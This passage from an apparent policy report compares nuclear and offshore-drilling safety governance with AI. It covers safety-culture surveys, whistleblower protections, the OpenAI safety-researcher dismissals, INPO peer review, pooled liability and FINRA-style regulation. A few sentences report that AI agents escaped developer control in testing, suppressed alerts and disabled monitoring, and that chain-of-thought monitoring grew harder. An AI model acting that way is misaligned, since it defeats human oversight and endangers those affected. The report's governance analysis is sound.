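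Meanwhile, the plant had few unplanned shutdowns, and the regulator regarded it as a good performer. Delaying shutdowns for inspection kept the plant generating electricity but also gave the leak more time to cause corrosion. Any measure that rewards uninterrupted running can therefore make a weak safety culture look strong.

The regulator had a similar weakness. Its inspector general, quoted by the National Research Council, found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before they would shut a plant down, when they should have asked whether they still had reasonable assurance of safety. They let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002 despite strong indications that it was breaking its licence conditions. The inspector general also found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had influenced the decision.

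Afterwards the regulator fined the company, taught its inspectors about safety culture and wrote procedures for assessing culture at plants whose performance had declined. But those procedures could have come too late at Davis-Besse, because its performance had not declined on any measure that the regulator was watching.

### Whether culture scores predict safety

The best evidence comes from a questionnaire that INPO gave to staff at 63 American nuclear plants, 97% of those operating. About 2,900 people answered, an average of 46 per plant, and the response rate was 48%. In 2012, Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the scores with each plant's safety record. They published the research with Kenneth Koves of INPO in the journal *Safety Science* in 2014.

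Plants with better overall culture scores generally had fewer problems in the same period. The score correlated significantly with four measures: emergency reactor shutdowns, hours lost to forced outages, inspectors' findings, and "cross-cutting aspects", which are labels inspectors attach to a finding when it reflects a broader weakness such as poor problem-solving.

Two measures can be "significantly" correlated even when the link between them is weak. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and with 63 plants a value of about 0.25 in either direction is enough to pass the usual statistical test. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, which at r = 0.25 is only about 6%. A significant result therefore shows that a link probably exists, but gives little indication of how closely a plant's score tracks its safety.

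It is even weaker evidence about causes. Staff at a plant that has just had several emergency shutdowns may rate its culture harshly because of them, so the shutdowns could lower the score rather than poor culture causing the shutdowns. A prosperous owner might pay for both newer equipment and better training, which would produce a correlation even if culture had no effect. More than half the people invited to answer did not, and the least trusting employees may have been the most likely not to respond. The inspectors' labels are themselves judgements about things like culture, so a correlation with them partly shows that staff and inspectors agree.

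None of the four outcomes is core damage, the accident people most want to prevent, so the study can link culture only to everyday problems. Morrow and Barnes called for more research into whether the relationships last. Researchers could survey the same plants repeatedly to see whether scores fall before performance does, though they might still miss a slow decline like the one at Davis-Besse.

Some critics think the idea of safety culture is circular. The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that it had become a convenient explanation after accidents, and that it drew attention away from power and resources, such as who sets the budget and who has to live with it. Investigators who infer a bad culture from an accident are reasoning in a circle if they then use that culture to explain the accident. This is a fair criticism of much that people write after disasters, but not of the Telos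 survey, because workers at Texas City answered it before the accident there. Silbey's point about budgets also applies to remedies, because a company that responds to a poor score with posters and training days does nothing about the people who decide how much maintenance to postpone.

### Protecting people who object

The freedom to raise concerns is the trait that the law can most easily enforce. A nuclear worker in the United States who suffers retaliation for reporting a safety problem has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employer cannot, the department can order it to reinstate the worker and pay compensation.

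The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also punish the plant, and it forbids employment agreements that stop staff from talking to it. If it suspects that people at a plant are afraid to speak, it can demand a plan to fix the problem, even if it hasn't proved that anybody retaliated. It did so at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 2016. This power is valuable because a dismissal can frighten colleagues whether or not it was lawful.

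These rights have not always been enough. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, spent several years in the 1990s objecting to the plant's handling of used fuel, and described hostility from colleagues and managers. The law protecting him had existed since 1978, but the regulator ordered the owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how it treated employees' concerns only after his case became a national scandal in 1996. In Japan, the inspector Kei Sugaoka told officials in 2000 about damage that TEPCO had concealed at Fukushima Daiichi, and the officials gave his name to the company.

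California's SB 53 gives some similar protection to safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to address it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The law does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR.

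### The dismissals at OpenAI

That gap mattered within a year of the law taking effect. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

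Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three describe different reasons. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but told him this only orally and without details. Balesni said it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni rejected these grounds in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees. They said that OpenAI had still been writing its rules for the METR inquiry while Korbak worked on it, and that he had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruitment, had asked the IT department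 to remove that access, and had reported the email within minutes of opening it by mistake.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's reply of 9 October. The company said its investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

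The researchers suspect another motive. They had been pressing developers to commit to preserving the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, in a form people can monitor. OpenAI's newest model had become harder to monitor in this way. Korbak believed his warnings about this were the real reason he was fired. Balesni wrote that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On the other hand, they had been criticising OpenAI openly for some time. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi, who is generally critical of the company, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that it let him say so.

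Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Employers have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, and leaking confidential material is a real offence. But as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would also have reason to deny it, so the denial does little to reassure the remaining staff. They know that two colleagues say they lost their jobs over contact with outside safety groups, and that this contact was part of their work. A cautious employee will now avoid such contact unless the company spells out what it permits, as Korbak and colleagues asked it to do. Written rules would take OpenAI little effort and would help whichever side is telling the truth.

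The dismissals also followed several reorganisations. The Next Web reports that in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote on leaving that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the successor team in February 2026, after 16 months. A company can have good reasons to dissolve a separate safety team, such as moving its members closer to the people building the models. But frequent changes make it harder for staff to know who is responsible for a problem, the weakness Kemeny's commission found after Three Mile Island.

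### California's allegation about OpenAI's culture

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, describes the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices in question.

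OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The safeguards include more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misbehaving agents quickly, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The cause could still be cultural even if, as OpenAI argues, every major developer shares the problem, because companies that compete closely may all neglect the same thing. But Silbey's objection applies if the state infers the culture from the attack. The state has stronger grounds in the allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, which documents from before July could confirm or refute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.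 If staff missed the signs, they may only have needed better monitoring, but if managers saw them and carried on, they were choosing speed over safety.

### Whether AI developers can form a safety culture

David Manheim, who studies risk and policy, has argued that AI lacks most of the conditions in which safety cultures form. People in the field do not agree on what the risks are. The worst dangers are rare, lie in the future and mostly threaten people other than those creating them, so developers are not reminded of these dangers in their daily work. Checklists and drills reinforce safety habits in other industries, but they deal with familiar hazards. AI companies also inherited their habits from universities, which value openness and seldom consider the dangers of their own research, and from start-ups that prize speed. The companies do not hire for an interest in safety, and unlike airlines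 or nuclear operators, they do not expect all work to stop when a safety problem appears. He thinks audits become a formality when the people involved do not care about safety.

Disagreement about risk is an obstacle, but nuclear experts disagreed too, and before Three Mile Island most of them were studying the wrong kind of leak. They still agreed on the outcome to avoid, which AI developers do not. Wang estimated that the 1,386 signatories of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development made up roughly 8 to 10% of the staff of frontier developers. That is a substantial minority, and some who agreed may not have signed. It is probably easier to agree on the narrower proposition that AI agents must not break into other people's computers.

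Manheim's point about exposure is weaker. Core melts, too, are rare and threaten the neighbours, and most reactor operators never experience one. Workers at Texas City were so exposed to danger that many feared for their lives, but this did not produce a good safety culture because the people who set budgets and priorities worked elsewhere. Exposure seems to help mainly when the people exposed can spend money on the problem.

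His argument about routines is now partly out of date. OpenAI's agents have repeatedly escaped its control in testing, and in October, according to the Associated Press, the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. These hazards are now familiar, and checklists and drills built around them would give people regular practice in stopping work for safety.

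Manheim is more convincing about priorities, although he describes the nuclear industry too favorably. Davis-Besse kept running when it should have shut down, and Millstone resisted an engineer who was trying to help it. Both plants developed a better safety culture after a regulator with the power to keep their reactors shut insisted on change. This suggests that AI companies need not wait until everyone cares about safety before accepting audits. Manheim also thinks early audits could help make a lack of safety widely known.

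Measuring a change in safety culture would be harder at AI companies than it was at nuclear plants. INPO could compare 63 plants, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. With six companies, a correlation between culture and incidents would have to exceed 0.8 to pass the same statistical test. Researchers could instead survey dozens of teams inside those companies and follow them for several years. They might learn which teams hide problems, but teams at one company share the same executives, so researchers would learn much less about the people with the most power to trade safety for speed.

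## Peer review and shared liability among competing companies

Outsiders have little influence over the executives who decide how much a company spends on safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, the owners of American reactors formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, which let executives put pressure on their peers. They had a strong interest in doing so, partly because federal law already made them share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Some researchers and executives now want AI developers to adopt similar arrangements, although AI developers compete much more directly than reactor owners did.

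### Why reactor owners inspect one another

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for about a year, kept other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut while it checked them, and demanded expensive changes from every owner. The phrase "hostages of each other" became a popular description of the owners, because one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them, including those that ran their own reactors well.

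*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force for change afterwards. The utilities set up INPO within months of the accident. Its early tasks were to set standards, evaluate how plants operated, set training criteria and analyse operating experience (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Joining is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

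### How an evaluation works

Around the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It now also monitors operating data continuously. In each evaluation, INPO staff, joined by engineers, operators and managers borrowed from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching control-room crews, maintenance jobs and training exercises. The borrowed employees do the same work at their own companies, so they recognise shortcuts and excuses, and they take useful ideas back. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

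The team's leaders present the findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade embarrasses them in front of the people whose opinion they value most. INPO does not make the grades public. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator did not have to release INPO reports it had received. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly, but it also keeps people living near a badly run plant from finding out what the inspectors think of it.

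INPO cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor, but it has some financial influence. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and that insurer takes INPO's grades into account. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

### Peach Bottom

The history of Peach Bottom, whose operators slept on duty, shows how much these pressures could achieve without the regulator. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted that history in a confidential letter to a committee of the owner's board in January 1988. Outsiders can now read the letter because the owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent it to the regulator with a covering note by one of its senior executives (Austin, 1988).

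In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of decline and told the company's two top executives that they were worried about supervision, standards and accountability. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Management was so defensive at the meeting afterwards that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In March 1986 operators mishandled control rods, and Pate met both executives privately to complain that the plant had not trained its staff on similar events elsewhere. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to 4.

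The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 and criticised the operators' generally complacent attitude. On 31 March 1987, after reports of sleeping operators, it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO had correctly identified poor attitudes and weak supervision, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that it knew operators were sleeping. Witnesses later told company investigators that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

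The company asked for INPO's help only after the shutdown. INPO assembled five people from the industry to advise the company, and in August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that management's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September the executives nevertheless gave the regulator the impression that the problems lay mainly at the plant. Lando Zech, the regulator's chairman, rebuked them. His spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech. INPO again gave a rating of 5 in its next evaluation. When its team presented the results in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

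Pate bypassed the executives by writing to the board. Later that month, Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate response. By September 1988 the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). Zech had meanwhile insisted on substantial changes at all levels of the company before a restart, which did not happen until 1989.

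INPO recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the executives act on it. The shutdown gave the board an urgent reason to listen, and Pate, as a fellow member of the industry, could then tell the directors that their own managers were the problem. Peer review seems to have helped Peach Bottom most after the plant had stopped earning money.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

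American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. Their capacity factor, which is the electricity they produce as a share of what they would produce at full power all year, rose from about 56% in 1980 to about 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and has usually been above 90% since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Camacho describes a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO accounted for part of the progress. Safety and profit often went together. Jeff Place, an executive vice-president at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

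INPO's contribution is hard to measure because it inspected every plant, leaving no comparison group. In the same years, the regulator imposed new requirements, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst reactors. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought nearly half of the country's reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency. Most of the fall in automatic shutdowns happened in the 1980s, before these changes, so competition cannot explain it. INPO and the regulator are better explanations, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

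Peer review also misses some hazards. INPO's visits did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. After Chernobyl showed that an accident in one country could damage the industry everywhere, reactor operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to organise similar reviews worldwide. TEPCO, which operated Fukushima Daiichi, was a member, but WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant, so they were of little use for catching the company's mistaken assumption about tsunamis. After the Fukushima accident, WANO extended its reviews to design and emergency preparation.

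The American system is now being tested by companies that did not exist at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics thought it too early to commit, while Oklo, which has support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, hoped to join. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, and in July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join as an operating member. The regulator's changes to its oversight will cut routine inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026), and Nieh has defended reductions by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is weakest for companies that have never run a reactor and have not joined INPO, which maintains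 that culture.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover the full cost of a major reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from that cost. The reactor operator's insurance pays for harm to the public even if a supplier was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue. After a sufficiently serious release of radioactive material, they do not have to prove negligence either.

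Each large plant must carry the maximum private insurance available, now $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country pays a retrospective charge, whichever plant had the accident. The maximum is currently about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge, or about $166 million, and an owner pays no more than about $25 million of it in any year. With about 95 reactors, the total is:

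$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

The companies' liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set money aside. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes the layer of coverage above private insurance as the government's. The government did provide that layer at first, but a 1975 amendment began moving the cost to reactor owners. They have never had to pay it, because private insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island.

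An owner of 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The newsletter writer aashishreddy argues that this gives each operator a strong incentive to monitor the others' safety. A rough calculation suggests that the incentive is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of the other 94 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the whole pool. The expected charge would be 94 × 0.0001 × $166 million, or about $1.6 million per reactor per year, much less than the cost of one simple emergency shutdown. A smaller charge existed before Three Mile Island, and it did not lead owners to inspect one another. Fear of losing their own plants to public anger was probably a much stronger motive.

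Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to buy insurance for damage above it. Compensation for Fukushima has come to several times the $16 billion cap. The value of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows well. If an accident causing $100 billion of damage occurred once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, the $84 billion above the cap would average $840,000 per reactor per year. If it occurred once in 10,000 years, the average would be $8.4 million. A large reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be roughly 10 cents to a dollar per megawatt-hour. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it came to less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The cap is a subsidy, but it looks like a small one unless accidents are much more likely than the industry believes.

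### Would AI developers police one another?

David Victor and Akhil Bhardwaj both argue that AI companies are hostages of one another, as the utilities were, but they describe different problems. In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor explained that nuclear power was only as viable as its worst performer, so every company had an interest in policing the rest. Bhardwaj begins with the danger of a race, in which one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly and others may feel compelled to follow.

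AI companies share a reputation, at least in a catastrophe. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Smaller failures may instead benefit competitors, because a business that loses confidence in one AI developer can usually buy from another. Households in Philadelphia in 1987 could not switch to another utility because their own had inattentive operators.

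Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, and state regulators let them charge customers for reasonable costs. They lost no sales by spending money on safety or by showing another utility how they ran a control room. AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and staff. Thomas points out that Anthropic gave up a safety commitment because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. RAND, a research institute, also cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that companies will regulate their own security adequately. Many reactor owners have sold electricity in competitive markets since the 1990s and stayed in INPO, so competition does not rule out peer review. But INPO was nearly 20 years old when that competition began, and a utility that learns to avoid shutdowns takes few customers from its neighbours.

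Because there are few frontier AI developers, an agreement among them is easier to reach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten such companies in the United States, and Victor would begin with a small group of these and expand later. However, every visiting expert would then work for a direct rival, so no company could count on a sympathetic reviewer. An American group would also leave out Chinese developers, although an accident in China could damage trust in the American companies too. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that anyone could enforce limits on the global frontier, partly because compliance is so hard to verify.

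Trade secrets would limit what reviewers could see. In the Los Angeles Times, Victor predicted that few firms would lend out important employees or risk losing intellectual property. He would instead hire engineers who care about safety and pay them well enough to stay. Reviewers could begin with subjects that reveal little of commercial value, such as how a company isolates its test environments, issues passwords to agents and cuts off an agent that misbehaves. The Hugging Face breach was partly a failure of these precautions. Victor thinks nuclear power offers more lessons about the risks of operating a technology than about those of inventing one. An INPO for AI could therefore catch careless handling of a model long before anyone knew how to evaluate the model itself.

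The biggest difference is that AI has no regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom. Victor told KPBS that almost every successful example of self-regulation he knew of had a government ready to step in. American electricity companies, for instance, began policing the grid's reliability after a giant blackout because they expected the government to do it more harshly otherwise. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill similarly found that the offshore drilling industry would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, though the commission did not think oversight could succeed alone.

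The oil industry responded to the spill by creating the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying organisation. The commission had wanted a safety body independent of the institute, since an organisation that lobbies against regulation is poorly placed to criticise its own members. AI companies would also be tempted to house their safety body in an association they already control.

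The American government has little capacity to threaten AI companies with something worse. Sexton notes in *Check Before Launch* that government vetting of new models is voluntary and that the responsible office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of only $15 million. Lawsuits may supply some of the missing pressure. Victor thinks AI companies may already face enormous liability, and California's case against OpenAI also gives its competitors reason to worry. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, whereas the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant although it had not had an accident.

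### Turning an industry forum into a regulator

AI developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that helps them coordinate how they manage risk. According to Thomas, every major American developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. Membership is voluntary, the government does not supervise the Forum, and the Forum has no legal authority over its members. It resembles INPO in its first weeks more than the later INPO that confronted Philadelphia Electric, and it has no regulator like the NRC to back it up. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about such bodies. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by using the companies' own expertise. INPO's history supports that conclusion, provided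 that "voluntary" covers initiatives that companies would find very difficult to leave.

Thomas thinks the forum needs compulsory membership. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join to trade securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Minor changes by FINRA take effect immediately, but the agency has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the business. Members' fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.

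Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require companies above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue to join a similar body built from the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to run further specified tests and either fix the problem or keep the model off the market. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the release and fine the company, and the supervising agency could sue if the body did nothing. Because every competitor would face the same rules, none would lose customers by obeying them. A law could also protect the companies from antitrust claims when they agree on safety standards.

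The idea advanced quickly during 2026. In June Google proposed its own version (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). By August the White House was reportedly reviewing a FINRA-style regulator (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, *Lawfare Daily*, 2026). The commitments executives made at the White House in September were much weaker because they left each company to regulate itself.

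The advocacy group ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules. Thomas accepts that the industry could capture the body, but replies that companies already influence policy by lobbying in private, and that public rule-making would at least make their influence visible. His answer depends on a supervising agency that is willing to overrule the industry and understands the subject well enough to know when it should. A timid agency would probably approve whatever a dozen powerful members agreed on.

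A FINRA for AI would also differ from INPO in its power to punish companies, which supporters of both tend to overlook. People at a nuclear plant can be fairly frank with INPO because it leaves punishment to the regulator. Engineers at an AI company would have reason to be more guarded with a body that could fine their employer or suspend its product. Victor draws a related distinction between regulation that helps everyone learn about new risks and regulation that imposes penalties. AI may need a separate organisation for each, as nuclear power has.

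### Liability for an AI disaster

A version of Price-Anderson could give AI companies a financial stake in one another's safety. Hatz found that researchers have examined nuclear liability law as a precedent, including how it concentrates liability on operators and requires insurance. Ordinary lawsuits do little to deter catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it owns. As Thomas points out, a developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that point. One proposed remedy is to award extra damages after near misses, when the company can still pay. Legislators or courts would then have to define a near miss, which has already been difficult in incident reporting.

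Pooling would work differently with so few members. If six developers shared a fund of $16 billion equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion after an accident at any one of them, a substantial sum even for companies that spend billions on a single generation of models. Each developer would pay a sixth of the cost of its own accidents, compared with about a hundredth for the owner of one reactor, so pooling would weaken a developer's incentive to be careful less than it weakens a reactor owner's. Each developer would also have much more reason to send inspectors to the other five.

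Reactor owners cannot get an operating licence without joining the liability pool, whereas AI developers need no licence. It is usually obvious which reactor has leaked, but if criminals modify a published model and use it to shut down a hospital, lawyers could argue for years about who caused the harm. Price-Anderson avoids such disputes by making the operator's insurance pay no matter who was at fault, but an AI developer would object strongly to covering any harm that strangers might do with its model.

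*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes moving liability in nearly the opposite direction. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. In the version Thomas describes, if one member had a serious lapse, the whole body could lose its certification and every other member its legal protection. That would deliberately make the companies hostages of each other. Thomas objects that there might be little peer pressure in a body with only a few members, and that developers could stay out.

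Both approaches need someone who can judge a developer's precautions. Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification could create one. INPO does part of this for companies that insure reactors, but AI still lacks the necessary standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a federal plan proposed by OpenAI whose liability provisions depend on the undefined term "severe risk". An insurer cannot set a sensible premium for a risk its contract does not define, and a court would find it just as hard to decide when a developer had earned protection.

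## Independent regulators and inspectors on site

The regulator that closed Peach Bottom in 1987 had been a separate agency for only 12 years. Before that, one agency both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Offshore drilling in the United States and nuclear power in Japan had similar arrangements until disasters discredited them. An agency with both jobs has a conflict of interest, because strict enforcement delays or stops the projects it is supposed to encourage.

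### Separating promotion from policing

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage companies to build reactors and to make sure the reactors were safe. The conflict between these duties became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, emergency water escaped through the broken pipe before it could cool the simulated core. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted that its cooling standards were strict enough. Critics concluded that the agency had played down such doubts to keep reactor projects moving.

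Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. Four years later, Kemeny's commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC worked. The NRC became much tougher after Three Mile Island, as its treatment of Philadelphia Electric showed. Yet in 2001 it let Davis-Besse keep running partly to save the owner money, which shows that a regulator can sympathise with companies even a quarter of a century after losing any duty to promote them.

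The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Department of the Interior, enforced offshore safety rules but also had a direct financial interest in drilling. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds, often more than $10 billion a year. It had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The department's inspector general had found staff accepting gifts from oil companies, and one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

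A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the interior secretary announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service. By October 2011, one office collected revenue, one bureau handled leasing, and another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, enforced safety rules. New rules required drilling crews to carry out negative-pressure tests and an engineer to certify plans for lining and cementing a well.

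The results were mixed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted the head of the safety regulator to serve a fixed term, to protect against political pressure. The Interior Department did not adopt this, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. American waters have not had another blowout on that scale, but such blowouts were also rare before 2010.

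Japan made the most thorough change. Its old regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. In September 2012 the government created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners, under the environment ministry. The authority's staff were not supposed to return to jobs promoting nuclear power. Every reactor had to meet new rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and power cuts before it could restart, whatever its old licence allowed.

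The authority has used its powers against large companies at great cost to them. From 2021 to 2023 it barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's biggest plant, because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might lie under the reactor. The old regulator would probably have done neither. But the authority still depends on companies for information. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The authority's reviewers had largely accepted the data before an informant told the authority about the problem.

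### How resident inspectors work

A regulator that relies on documents and occasional visits sees mainly what a company chooses to show it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore began posting resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. These government employees work permanently at one plant and may go anywhere in it. After Three Mile Island, the commission expanded the programme until at least two inspectors worked at every site, with more at the largest.

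The plant's owner must provide resident inspectors with a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The inspectors go through the same security and radiation checks as the staff. They may talk to workers in private, and workers may privately bring them concerns. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

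On a typical morning a resident inspector reads the control-room logs and the staff's overnight fault reports, looks over the control panels, asks the operators about anything odd, and sits in on the managers' planning meeting. Later in the week he might follow the pipes of an emergency cooling system to confirm that each valve is in the right position, watch a test of a diesel generator, or check that nobody has propped open a fire door. He also examines the engineers' reasons for leaving a doubtful part in service. He does some of this work at night or at weekends. Specialists from a regional office visit to cover subjects that need more expertise, such as radiation protection.

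The commission normally publishes the resident inspectors' findings every quarter. It grades each finding by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high, and plants with worse grades get more inspections. Owners can ask for trade secrets to be withheld, and the commission decides whether to agree.

A resident inspector cannot order a reactor to shut down. If he finds that an emergency pump does not work, the plant's licence usually gives the owner a fixed time to repair it or shut the reactor down, and he can see whether the owner complies. For anything more serious, he calls his superiors, who can send a team or order a shutdown, as they did at Peach Bottom. He has influence largely because everyone at the plant knows he can make that call.

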